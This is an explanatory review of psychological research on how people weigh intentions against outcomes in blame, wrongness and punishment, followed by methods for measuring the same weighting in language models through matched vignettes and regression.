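# How language models weigh intentions against consequences when judging people

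## How people weigh intention and outcome

When someone harms another person, people can judge the act by what the person meant to do, by what happened, or by both. In an example from *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), Hal and Peter drink beer in the same bar on a snowy Sunday, drive home drunk, and lose control of their cars on the slick road. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. According to the paper, under Massachusetts law Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. The two men were equally careless, and neither wanted to hurt anyone. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like this, in which people are judged differently because of results they didn't control.

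Many people now ask language models who was in the wrong. Developers train a base model only to predict text, before any training to act as an assistant. They make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on example answers and usually on preference data, which are records of which of two answers a human or AI rater preferred. Testing whether either kind of model weighs intentions and consequences as people do requires knowing how people weigh them. Psychologists have measured this, but their results depend a good deal on exactly what they ask.

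An intention is what a person is trying to bring about, and an outcome is what actually happens. On the standard philosophical definition, which Cushman took as a starting point, someone brings about a result intentionally if they both want and foresee it. A stricter definition adds that the result must come about by the means the person planned. Foresight is only the belief that the result will follow, whether or not the person wants it. Ordinary speakers don't always keep foresight and intention separate, and they more readily call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, which is known as the side-effect effect. A motive is the reason behind an intention. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* (Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neighbour who cheats on his tax return to pay for his daughter's education. He intends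 to cheat, and his motive is her schooling.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, without any intention to harm. Lawyers distinguish it from recklessness, which is knowingly taking a serious and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person should have known of the risk but did not.

Researchers usually ask for four kinds of verdict. Wrongness and permissibility are about the act, meaning how wrong it was and whether it was morally allowed. Blame is about the person, and punishment is about what others should do to that person. These verdicts can differ in the same case, as when someone thinks the father was plainly wrong to cheat on his taxes but blames him only a little.

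### The four-case design

To separate the effects of intention and outcome, researchers write a short case, or vignette, and vary each feature independently. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* (Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. Valerie, who has to drive home, asks her friend Cindy to order her a cocktail without alcohol. In half of the versions Cindy thinks the cocktail is alcohol-free, and in the other half she thinks it contains alcohol. Valerie then either drives home safely or is unfit to drive and has an accident. If Cindy means well, the case is classed as no harm when Valerie gets home safely and accidental harm when she crashes. If Cindy thinks she is ordering alcohol, it is attempted harm when Valerie gets home safely and intentional harm when she crashes.

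This vignette doesn't establish that Cindy wants a crash. Only her belief changes between versions, and readers have to infer any ill will. Researchers often vary only belief and call it intention, which matters when comparing their numbers.

A small data set shows how the arithmetic goes. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, had 27 students at Beijing Normal University judge 40 stories in all four versions, 160 judgments each, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The students rated the act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). These were the average ratings, with the differences worked out along the edges:

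| | Harmless outcome | Harmful outcome | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral intention | 5.86 (no harm) | 3.48 (accidental harm) | 2.38 |
| Harmful intention | 2.32 (attempted harm) | 1.29 (intentional harm) | 1.03 |
| Intention effect | 3.54 | 2.19 | |

The intention effect is how much the verdict changes when the intention goes from neutral to harmful and the outcome stays the same. It averages about 2.86 points across the two outcomes. The outcome effect is how much the verdict changes when the outcome goes from harmless to harmful and the intention stays the same, and it averages about 1.71 points. So these students gave more weight to intention, but a harmful outcome still made their verdict 2.38 points harsher when the intention was neutral, on a scale that spans only six points. When the intention was harmful, the outcome made a smaller difference of 1.03 points. Statisticians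 call this dependence of one effect on the other an interaction.

A single number is handy for comparing one group of judges with another. The intention share is the intention effect divided by the sum of the two effects:

intention share = 2.86 / (2.86 + 1.71) ≈ 0.63

The share is 0 for a judge who ignores intentions and 1 for a judge who ignores outcomes. The intention and outcome effects add up to the gap between the ratings for intentional harm and no harm, here 5.86 − 1.29 = 4.57. The intention effect minus the outcome effect equals the rating for attempted harm minus the rating for accidental harm, here 3.48 − 2.32 = 1.16. The share is therefore 0.5 + 1.16 / (2 × 4.57), which is again 0.63. It is above one half exactly when the judge is harsher on a failed attempt than on an accident.

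The share doesn't show whether the outcome counts for more when the person meant harm or when the person meant well. Suppose another group rated accidental and attempted harm each one point more leniently than the Beijing students did and gave the same ratings otherwise. Their share would still be 0.63, but the outcome would count for more when the person meant harm (2.03 points) than when the person meant well (1.38), the reverse of the Beijing pattern. Anyone who reports the share should therefore report the four averages too.

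The ends of the scale also distort the results. Attempted harm was already rated 2.32 and the lowest possible rating is 1, so a harmful outcome could lower the rating by at most 1.32 points. It lowered it by 1.03. Part or all of the interaction may come from this lack of room. If the scale had extended below 1 and the harmful outcome had also lowered the ill-meaning person's rating by the full 2.38 points, the share would have been 3.54 / (3.54 + 2.38), or about 0.60. The floor therefore changes the share rather little here, though it could account for the whole interaction. Harsher judges or more gruesome stories would leave even less room, and a judge who gives every attempted harm the lowest rating will appear to give no weight to whether the attempt succeeds.

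Gan and colleagues also ran a version about helping, in which 28 other students rated how much praise a person deserved for an act that was or was not meant to help, and that did or did not help. Intention changed praise by 1.96 points and outcome by 1.44, so intention made up 0.58 of the two effects combined. The two effects did not interact.

### Why outcomes count for more in some verdicts

The Beijing students judged only permissibility. Cushman tested whether people's judgments depend on which moral question they are asked. His vignettes separately varied the two parts of intention, desire and belief, along with the outcome. In one setting, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the hand gets burned. Eight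 settings with eight versions each made 64 stories. Volunteers on a research website each read eight stories and answered the same kind of question about all of them, and 160 people answered each kind.

Cushman reported the percentage of the variation in the ratings that each factor explained. The last column below converts these percentages into an approximate intention share. Variation grows with the square of an effect, so the conversion takes the square root of each percentage, then adds the roots for belief and desire. Adding them is reasonable because the factors hardly interacted.

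| Verdict | Belief | Desire | Outcome | Approximate intention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% | 0.88 |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% | 0.88 |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% | 0.69 |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% | 0.72 |

The outcome hardly affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in judgments of blame and punishment. People blamed Jenny somewhat less when she tried to burn her partner and failed than when she succeeded, and they blamed her a little when she burned her partner by accident. In both cases, the outcome changed how much they blamed her more than it changed how wrong they thought she had been. This roughly matches the common reaction to Hal and Peter, who seem to have acted equally wrongly but to deserve different penalties.

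Belief mattered more than desire in all four verdicts, most clearly in the three other than punishment. Cushman interprets this to mean that a host does wrong if he serves a cake he believes is poisonous, even if he has no wish to hurt the guest, but not if he only hopes the cake is poisonous without believing it.

Cushman proposed that two processes explain the split between verdicts. In one, people start from the harm and identify who caused it. In the other, they start from the action and consider the mental state behind it. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility rely mainly on the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment rely on both. The two can conflict over an accident, where causing the harm counts toward blame and the lack of intent counts against it.

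Cushman tested an odd prediction of the proposal, that people should judge a failed attempt at harm more leniently if the victim is then harmed in another way. Suppose Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails because the partner lets go of the metal. In one version nobody gets hurt. In another, the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and burns a hand on it. Jenny has done the same thing in both. But if blame comes partly from a search for the cause of a harm, people should blame her less in the second version, because she didn't cause the burn. In the first version there is no harm to explain, so their judgment depends only on her bad intention. People did assign less blame and punishment when the harm came about by another route. For wrongness, the weight of each factor stayed about the same, though ratings were slightly lower overall. It is hard to see why a single process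 that simply added up intention and harm would produce these results.

Later work only partly supports this. In a 2022 experiment, Gaboriaud and colleagues asked 80 French psychology students to hand out penalty tokens for cases like Cindy's cocktail. Intention, outcome and causation each affected the punishment, and intention counted for more when the person had caused the harm. Two years later, Gaboriaud and colleagues had 145 students each judge both wrongness and blame, using 64 scenarios in place of Cushman's eight settings. They found no clear difference between the two judgments in how much intention or outcome counted. They varied only the belief part of intention, which may have made a difference harder to detect. But they used Cushman's own wording, so it is safer to conclude that punishment is sensitive to outcomes and that how much blame depends on them is unsettled.

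The permissibility figures also differ. The share is about 0.88 among Cushman's web volunteers and 0.63 among the Beijing students, although both experiments used seven-point scales with the same two end labels. The stories, the populations and the way the researchers presented the cases all differed. The two experiments don't show which of these differences is responsible, so neither number should be treated as the human value.

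### Why a bad outcome makes a person look worse

A raw outcome effect doesn't show why people's judgments change. They may simply be reacting to the harm, or the harm may change what they believe about the person, such as how careful he or she was. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery set out to separate these possibilities and also asked whether people would stand by the effect once they noticed it.

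The study's main case involves two mothers, Anna and Beth. Each leaves her two-year-old son next to a full bath for five minutes while she answers the telephone, believing he will stay where he is. Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him. One group of 196 Americans read about either Anna or Beth (a between-subjects design, where each judge sees one version of a case), and 95 others read about both (a within-subjects design, where each judge sees all versions and can compare them). The table gives the outcome effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings (by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). It also gives the percentage of the within-subjects group who rated the two mothers identically.

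| Verdict | d, one mother seen | d, both mothers seen | Rated both the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Every effect shrinks when people can compare the mothers. Average ratings of wrongness and blame still differ, but only because a small minority judges the mothers differently. The effects on permissibility are too small to distinguish from chance. The minority is larger for punishment, where more than a third of the people who compared the mothers would punish Anna more. The results were similar for a toymaker who uses untested paint that does or does not turn out to contain lead, and when Kneer and Machery asked people about the principle in the abstract, without a story.

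Much of the philosophical work on moral luck assumes that people blame an unlucky agent more than a lucky one even when they compare the two cases. According to Kneer and Machery, most people don't, which largely resolves the puzzle of moral luck. Outcomes can still affect blame in everyday life, where people see only the case that happened.

In a further experiment, 566 people each read about only one mother and also said what she had known, what she should have realised, and how likely an accident had been. They credited Anna and Beth with the same knowledge and beliefs. But they put the chance of an accident at 59 per cent on average if the child had drowned and 47 per cent if he had not, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have foreseen the danger. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome to have been more likely beforehand because one knows that it happened.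 Kneer and Machery then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical check on whether one variable affects another by way of a third. It supported a chain in which the harm makes the accident seem more probable, so the mother seems more negligent for not foreseeing it, and her action therefore seems more wrong. In the toymaker case, once they had allowed for perceived probability and negligence, the outcome had no reliable effect on judgements of wrongness or blame, but it still had a direct effect on punishment.

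That chain could be defended on the grounds that an accident is perhaps evidence that it was likely, which would make it reasonable to think worse of the person who ran the risk. Kneer and Machery reply that negligence concerns the risk as it stood when the person acted, and that most of the difference in people's judgments disappears when they see both cases. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023), which reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, develops the same argument. If a factor affects people's judgments when they see one case but not when they can compare cases, Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence that the factor is not part of the concept people are applying. A sceptic might say that the comparison only makes people want to look consistent. The punishment results count somewhat against that, since many people still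 punish the unlucky agent more when they see both cases.

The first of the two stories concerns a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, who lodges her workers near a river. She decides there will be no flood this year and spends the flood protection money on new kitchens. Either the river stays low, or an unforeseen storm floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. The outcome effect was 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment among people who saw only one ending, and 0.49 and 0.63 among people who saw both. Of those who saw both, over 60 per cent assigned equal blame in the two endings, and 49 per cent assigned equal punishment. In the other story, about a man who speeds through an intersection that is either empty or not, 86 per cent assigned equal blame and 48 per cent assigned equal punishment.

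Kneer and Skoczeń also tried to remove the bias in people who learn of only one actual outcome. Asking them to estimate the risk before they learned the ending helped only a little. Describing both possible endings and then naming the real one worked better. In the flood story, this reduced the outcome's effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48 and its effect on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. When another group was told that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5 per cent, the outcome no longer reliably changed how likely they thought the flood was or how negligent they thought the farmer was. Its effect fell to 0.38 on blame and 0.63 on punishment. More than half of this group still rated the flood as likelier than 5 per cent, so the remedy is probably incomplete.

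The expert experiment is stronger evidence than the mediation analyses, which can show that perceived negligence and blame are related but not which came first. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues have long argued that blame comes first: people see a bad result, blame someone, and then find fault with that person's care to justify the blame. The expert's figure changed perceived risk directly and removed much of the outcome's effect on blame, as one would expect if perceived risk comes before blame. Some of the effect remained, so some of the blame appears to come straight from the harm, at least when people see one case alone.

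Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* that perceptions of negligence drive most judgments of accidents. They also argue that people who are told nothing about a person's precautions tend to assume there were none, and that people assume more negligence when the result is worse. They point out that two drivers may both want only to get home and both kill a pedestrian, yet the one who took every reasonable precaution goes free while the one who was speeding and using a phone goes to prison. The usual four combinations of intention and outcome don't capture this difference, because both drivers had the same intention and caused the same outcome.

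Their experiments use a story about a man named Garmess who hears noises upstairs, sees a shadow move, and kills the person in his daughter's room, who turns out to be either a burglar or her boyfriend. In the first experiment, with 300 people, the victim's identity affected punishment more than blame, explaining about 15 per cent of the variation in punishment and 4 per cent in blame. The second, with 241 people, used stronger contrasts. Garmess was either armed or unarmed, and the supposed intruder was either harmed or unharmed. Perceived negligence strongly predicted wrongness, blame and punishment in both experiments. In the second, the outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment, and people usually set high punishments only when Garmess seemed negligent and the outcome was bad. Outcome also affected punishment in an earlier study that Nobes and colleagues recount, in which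 a driver steers through a pile of leaves. Only 3 per cent of participants would send her to jail if the pile contained sticks, compared with 80 per cent if it contained two children.

In the first experiment, Nobes and colleagues varied negligence by giving Garmess a gun or a baseball bat, which made only a slight difference to the verdicts. The negligence that participants said they saw predicted the verdicts well, but that measure is open to Alicke's objection. Nobes and colleagues also do not accept that hindsight bias must be the whole explanation. People may be revising their estimate of a person's carelessness as they learn more, which need not be irrational.

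Either account changes how one should read the four-case design. Cushman's readers weren't told whether Jenny had asked the teacher about the heat or offered her partner gloves. When they blamed her for an accidental burn, some of what the design counts as an effect of the outcome may have been a judgment about her precautions.

### How far the pattern varies

Most of these figures come from Americans on a paid-task website or from students, many of them in psychology. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on other populations. The widest comparison, by Barrett and colleagues in 2016, covered ten communities. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to wrongdoers' mental states than people in eight small-scale societies with dense kinship ties. McNamara and colleagues reported a reversal in 2019, with the Yasawan people of Fiji judging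 accidental harm more severely than attempted harm. By the algebra above, this puts their intention share below one half.

Anthropologists offer a partial explanation. Some Pacific societies hold that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, and they settle disputes by looking at people's actions and the results. Kupfer and colleagues argue that working out someone's intentions helps people choose partners, but is less useful where kinship already determines whom they deal with. Where groups answer jointly for their members, it is also easier to agree that A caused B's death than to agree on whether A meant to.

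There are good reasons not to divide peoples into those who care about intentions and those who do not. Kupfer and colleagues note that every society in the ten-community comparison gave intention more weight in some scenarios than in others. Among the Turkana of East Africa, people openly discuss whether a man who deserted a cattle raid acted from cowardice before deciding to punish him. Nobes and colleagues also dispute what the Fijian result means. In the accident vignette, a man at a crowded party trips, falls and bruises a seated stranger's eye with his hand. Perhaps the Yasawans care about intentions as much as anyone but have stricter views about looking where one is going. Neither cross-cultural study measured perceived negligence, so this objection remains unanswered.

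At least one supposed difference in how people weigh intent has already disappeared in later research. Earlier researchers reported that people give less weight to intent when an act is disgusting than when it is harmful. Kupfer and colleagues report that this was no longer so when later researchers gave participants matching information about intent in both kinds of case, even in Iran, where purity matters a great deal. Some effects of outcomes, however, do appear in many countries. Kneer and Skoczeń cite evidence from 12 countries that people ascribe more intention and knowledge to someone who causes a more severe outcome, and similar findings among legal professionals in France and Germany.

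People within one society differ as well. Three-year-olds often blame accidents and deliberate harms equally. By four or five, children begin to excuse accidents when judging whether someone was naughty, but they base punishment on the outcome until about seven. Adults become harsher on accidents again between roughly 60 and 90, and they also see more negligence in them. Strong partisans in the United States give less weight to an innocent explanation when the wrongdoer belongs to the other side. One adult's weighting can also change with circumstances. People who judge while doing a second mental task condemn accidental harm more harshly, even though they can still tell it was accidental.

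## How the weighting is measured in a language model

A researcher can give a language model the same kind of four-case experiment that psychologists give people. Interpreting the results is harder than running the experiment, because a model can show an intention effect, or none, for reasons that have little to do with how it weighs intentions.

### From four versions to four coefficients

Each story needs two sentences that can change, one about what the person thought or wanted and one about what happened. In the cocktail story, these are the sentences about Cindy's belief and Valerie's drive home. The rest of the story should stay the same, word for word. The researcher then asks for one verdict on one version in a fresh session, because a model that rates wrongness and blame in the same answer, or sees the crash after the safe journey, can adjust its second rating to fit its first. Sometimes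 researchers want to test how earlier answers affect later ones. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated experiments in which people had judged several cases in turn, and gave the model a record of its earlier questions and answers.

A language model may give different answers to the same question because it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Researchers therefore repeat the question many times or, where the developer allows it, read the probabilities directly. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put each scenario to 22 models in three question forms, with the two answer options in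 both orders, ten times each. This gives 60 samples per scenario from each model, each in its own session. Using both orders averages out any preference for whichever option comes first.

The researcher then fits a regression to all the ratings:

verdict = b0 + bI·intention + bO·outcome + bIO·intention·outcome + a term for each vignette + error

Intention is coded 0 when neutral and 1 when harmful, and outcome is coded 0 when harmless and 1 when harmful. The averages from the 27 Beijing students show what the coefficients mean. A coefficient is negative when its factor makes the verdict harsher, because low ratings on the scale mean "forbidden".

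| Coefficient | Meaning | Beijing students |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Rating when the person meant no harm and none occurred | 5.86 |
| bI | Effect of a harmful intention when the outcome is harmless | −3.54 |
| bO | Effect of a harmful outcome when the intention is neutral | −2.38 |
| bIO | Change in the outcome's effect when the intention is harmful | +1.35 |

Adding all four gives 1.29, the rating for intentional harm. The coefficient bI is the intention effect for harmless outcomes only. The average intention effect is bI plus half of bIO, or about 2.86 points. Treating bI and bO as the average effects gives an intention share of 0.60 for these students instead of 0.63. Coding the factors as −½ and +½ avoids this error, because bI and bO are then the average effects.

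The vignette term gives each story its own baseline, because some stories end in a bruise and others in a death. A fuller statistical model also lets the effects of intention and outcome vary between stories. This variation adds uncertainty to the average effects, which researchers can reduce by adding stories but not by drawing more samples of each. If the intention effect has a standard deviation of one point across stories, the standard error of its average over ten stories is at least 1/√10, or about 0.32 points, however many samples the researcher draws of each. Using a hundred stories lowers that minimum to 0.1 points.

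With only four averages, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's is a poor substitute for the coefficients, because it can stay high even when the weighting is reversed. Swapping the Beijing ratings for accidental and attempted harm lowers the intention share from 0.63 to 0.37, so outcomes now get more weight than intentions, yet the swapped ratings still correlate with the originals at 0.88.

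Wu and Dreher, in their 2026 paper *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had models rate the character of a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The average ratings from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, correlated with people's at 0.92, even though it rated the doctor almost the same for keeping quiet as for going to a newspaper (4.09 and 4.08 out of 6). Wu and Dreher also cite a comparison of 156 experiments in which models reproduced main effects more reliably than interactions. Since bIO is an interaction, a model could well match people on the two main effects and still get bIO wrong.

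### Why trolley problems don't measure it

Many tests of machine morality use trolley problems, in which somebody will die and the model must choose who. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote 640 of them for *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), all about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The model must choose which of two groups in the car's path to save, and the groups differ in size, age, gender, fitness or social status.

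In these tests, the model chooses what someone should do. Nobody in the story has acted yet, so there is no intention to judge and no result that could be better or worse than the person intended. A model that always saves five people over one gives weight to numbers when choosing, but it could have any intention share. Someone can consistently think that a driver should save the larger group and that a driver who tried to do so and failed deserves no blame. Calling a model "consequentialist" because of its trolley choices therefore doesn't predict how large its outcome effect will be.

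*Morality is Contextual* (2025) makes the same distinction between choosing what to do, which it calls moral decision-making, and judging conduct, which it calls moral judgment. People's answers to the two can differ. A 2019 study of self-driving cars by Kallioinen and colleagues found a stark contrast between what people tend to do and what they want others to do. Sauter and Schirmer's scenarios also ask for a choice, such as whether to kill a kidnapper to free hostages, so their method is more likely than their results to apply to judging conduct.

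### An early comparison with people

*MoCa* (2023), by Nie, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford, examined judgements of other people's conduct. The researchers took 62 moral stories from four cognitive science papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each on whether the protagonist's act was permissible. Experts labelled the stories on five factors: whether the harm was a means to the good result or a side effect of it, whether the person used physical force, whether the harm would have happened anyway, whether the person benefited, and whether the person intervened on the source of the danger or on a victim.

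*MoCa* measures each factor by its average marginal component effect, which is the average probability of a "yes" across stories that have an attribute, minus the average across stories that have its opposite. If the average were 60 per cent for inevitable harm and 45 per cent for avoidable harm, the effect would be 0.15. In a balanced four-case experiment, the same calculation for intention gives exactly bI plus half of bIO. But the *MoCa* stories came from different experiments, and those with inevitable harm may differ from the rest in ways that a difference of averages can't correct for.

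GPT-4 agreed with people on 41.9 per cent of the moral stories, the highest score of any model. The figure looks worse than it is because Nie and colleagues sorted the human answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", and GPT-4 had little chance of agreeing on the 29 of 62 stories that were ambiguous. It gave one answer per story, and the researchers counted that answer as certain unless it expressed uncertainty. Answering "ambiguous" every time would have scored 47 per cent. GPT-4 did better on the clear stories. Given one that most people permitted and one that most people condemned, it ranked them correctly about 74 per cent of the time.

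People generally find harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model clearly showed this preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance about physical force. People were more lenient when the act also saved the person doing it, while those two models tended to be less lenient. Models with similar training also differed from one another.

The contrast between means and side effect is close to a contrast in intention, since someone who uses a death as a means must intend it, while someone who foresees a death as a side effect need not. But *MoCa* had no matched versions in which the same act, done with the same aim, turned out harmless, so its results can't be used to calculate an outcome effect or an intention share. It also tested only models from 2023 or earlier.

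### Familiar stories and small changes of wording

A model may reproduce the human pattern because its training data described the experiment. Psychologists have published their vignettes, usually with the results, and developers train models on much of the internet. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their first experiment, in which 590 people compared answers to 12 published vignettes. No model did significantly worse than ordinary people on any of five aspects of moral reasoning, even though the researchers had selected the best human answer to each vignette. They then wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding those facts.

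That reversal doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because the new scenarios were both unfamiliar and more cluttered. A better test would compare published stories with new ones of the same length and structure. If the intention effect differs between the two sets for the model but not for people, familiarity is the likely reason.

The four versions of a vignette differ by only a few words, so the model's ratings must also respond to these small changes. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 one-sentence descriptions of behaviour, each paired with a similarly worded version that had a different meaning. In one pair, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48,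 while GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all items, the ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at 0.54 for people and at between 0.80 and 0.99 for the four models. People's ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average and the models' by between 0.42 and 1.25.

A model that overlooked such changes would show a small intention effect even if it gave intentions a lot of weight. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, because all four models were small or are now old, and some of the reworded items were bizarre (one man stops his wife "from leaving earth"). A researcher can easily check for the problem by asking the model, in a separate session, what Cindy thought was in the glass, and then reporting the results with and without the stories it got wrong.

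A model's verdict can also change when the prompt is formatted differently but means the same thing. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes work by Lutz and colleagues in which minor variations in prompt formatting changed results dramatically. A researcher who tries ten formats and reports one could choose the format that gives the answer they prefer, so it is better to fix the prompts in advance and report every variant.

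*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) separates changes to the story from changes to how the researcher asks the question. Researchers can account for changes to the question by averaging over several forms of it, but people need to check changes to the story, since a paraphrase can alter the facts by accident. In that study, a model rewrote posts from a web forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites. Both found the central conflict intact in every one, and 94 per cent passed all five checks.

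### Irrelevant context

Irrelevant text can also affect verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short passages about things like a picnic or a foul smell to the instructions, then asked models whether other people's everyday behaviour was good, acceptable or wrong. The average shift in the verdicts' probabilities, ignoring direction, ranged from 6 to 48 percentage points across models. The largest was in Gemma-3-4B, a small model, where unpleasant passages made "wrong" 48 points more likely. On longer accounts of real disputes, the shifts reached 28 points, but their direction was no longer consistent across models.

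Irrelevant text that appears in all four versions of a vignette has a limited effect on the results, because a uniform shift cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rating from another. It becomes a problem if it pushes ratings to the end of the scale. Text that appears in only some versions is a bigger problem, and describing a harmful outcome always adds such text. For example, only the crash version of the cocktail story includes an accident, so a model might rate Cindy more harshly simply because that version is grimmer.

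Shaw and colleagues compared their unpleasant passages with neutral ones and with no passage. A similar control here could be an extra version in which Valerie gets home safely and hears on the radio that a stranger has crashed in another town. If this version also makes the verdict on Cindy harsher, part of the apparent outcome effect is a reaction to bad news in general.

### Ratings or free text

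Ratings are easy to analyse, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually get paragraphs. Models also sometimes write text when asked for only a number. In Almeida and colleagues' experiment on deception, Claude 2.1 wrote long-form text in 73 per cent of its answers and Llama 2 did so in all of them. Discarding such answers could skew the results if they cluster in particular cases. In another experiment, Claude 2.1 gave no valid answers about sexual consent. Researchers should at least report how many answers they lost in each version of a vignette.

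Models also often give ratings at the ends of the scale. When Wu and Dreher asked about the doctor's sense of duty, between 45 and 71 per cent of each model's answers gave the maximum on all three questions. This can hide an outcome effect, as the floor of the Beijing students' scale can. Milder harms and a scale from 0 to 100 should leave more room for ratings to differ.

Kilov and colleagues object to bare verdicts for a different reason. They argue that a system can predict what people will say without reasoning well about the case, so they ask models to list the relevant features, weight them and give reasons. That is a fair point about moral competence, but the weights a model states are a poor guide to what affects its verdict. Samway and colleagues found that models appealed mostly to duties and rules when they reasoned before choosing, and shifted towards consequences when they explained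 a choice already made. A count of how often a model mentions intentions could therefore change depending on whether the model is asked to reason before or after it chooses.

It seems best to measure the weighting with ratings and collect free text in separate sessions, to see whether the written verdicts shift in the same way. The text then has to be classified. Samway and colleagues did this with another language model and compared a sample of its labels with their own. The model scored 0.82 on a measure where 1 means no missed or mistaken labels, which is good but leaves enough error to hide a small effect.

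### Answers that barely vary

Nie and colleagues asked chat models about a few of their stories ten times each, at a high temperature, and got the same answer every time. This is an extreme case of a common pattern, in which models' answers vary less than people's. In one of the experiments that Almeida and colleagues repeated, the ratings within each condition had an average standard deviation of 1.62 among people and 0.88 among models.

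The difference matters for Cohen's d, because its divisor is the standard deviation. Suppose a bad outcome makes both people and a model one point harsher:

people: d = 1 / 1.62 = 0.62

model: d = 1 / 0.88 = 1.14

By the usual convention, the first effect is medium and the second is large, though both verdicts moved by one point. If the model's answers never varied, d would have no finite value. Almeida and colleagues therefore attribute part of the models' tendency to exaggerate human effects to the reduced variance in the models' answers. The rest must come from a larger difference in raw points.

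The two standard deviations measure different things. Much of the spread among people comes from disagreement between individuals, while a model's spread comes from randomly sampling tokens. Researchers can widen the model's spread by raising the temperature, as Almeida and colleagues did with GPT-4 to better see its range of answers. Telling a model to play different people does little to reproduce the human spread. When Wu and Dreher gave their models profiles that varied in age, gender and student status, an age difference of nearly 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale.

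The simplest remedy is to report effects in raw points on a scale that people and models both used. A researcher who needs a standardised figure can divide both differences by the human standard deviation. The intention share avoids the problem because the standard deviation cancels out. If intention moves a verdict by two points and outcome by one, the share is 0.67 however much the answers vary.

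A hundred nearly identical answers to one story will produce a tiny p-value, but they amount to little more than one observation of how the model responds to that story. Confidence intervals should therefore be calculated by resampling the stories.

### A design that would test the hypothesis

An experiment that tests whether models favour intentions more than people do should independently vary the intention, the outcome, the type of verdict and the evidence for the intention. The type of verdict matters because people weigh intentions and outcomes differently when they judge wrongness than when they assign punishment. The evidence can be the word of the person being judged or something independent of it.

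In the cocktail story, the first kind of evidence would be Cindy saying afterwards that she thought the drink was alcohol-free, or admitting that she knew it wasn't. The second kind would be a message she sent to another friend while ordering. Without this contrast, a large intention effect could mean either that the model gives intentions a lot of weight or that it treats whatever people say about their intentions as true. The researcher adds a term for the type of evidence to the regression and lets it interact with the other factors. If the intention effect is just as large when Cindy's own statement is the only evidence, the model is treating that statement as true. Excuses and admissions need separate comparisons, because an admission is usually easier to believe than an excuse.

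Each story should also include what precautions the person took and how likely the harm was beforehand, so that judges don't have to infer carelessness from the result. Leaving this information out of half the stories would show how much it affects the judgments.

Each story has eight versions, which combine two intentions, two outcomes and two kinds of evidence. Asking for four types of verdict on each version makes 32 questions per story. With 40 new stories and ten samples per question, spread over different wordings and answer orders, the full design needs 12,800 calls per model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that an experiment with 3,000 calls to five leading models took about an hour and cost about $30. At that rate, the full design would take a little over four hours and cost about $130 per model. The human comparison would cost more, because a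 new group of people has to judge the same stories, with each person seeing only one version of any story.

The hypothesis that models weigh intentions more heavily than people do would gain support if the models' intention share were higher than people's for the same verdict on the same stories. The stories would need to include independent evidence of what the person meant, and the ratings would need to be well away from the ends of the scale. An equal or lower share would count against the hypothesis. If the models' share is higher only when the evidence of intention is the person's own word, the models are more inclined than people to believe that word, and the experiment gives no reason to think they weigh intentions more heavily.

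## How models decide what someone intended

A judge who cares only about intentions still has to decide what the intention was. The cocktail story makes this fairly easy by stating what Cindy believed. Accounts of real conduct often don't say what the person believed, so the judge has to infer the intention from what the person did and what happened as a result. Two judges who give intentions the same weight can therefore disagree about a case because they infer different intentions.

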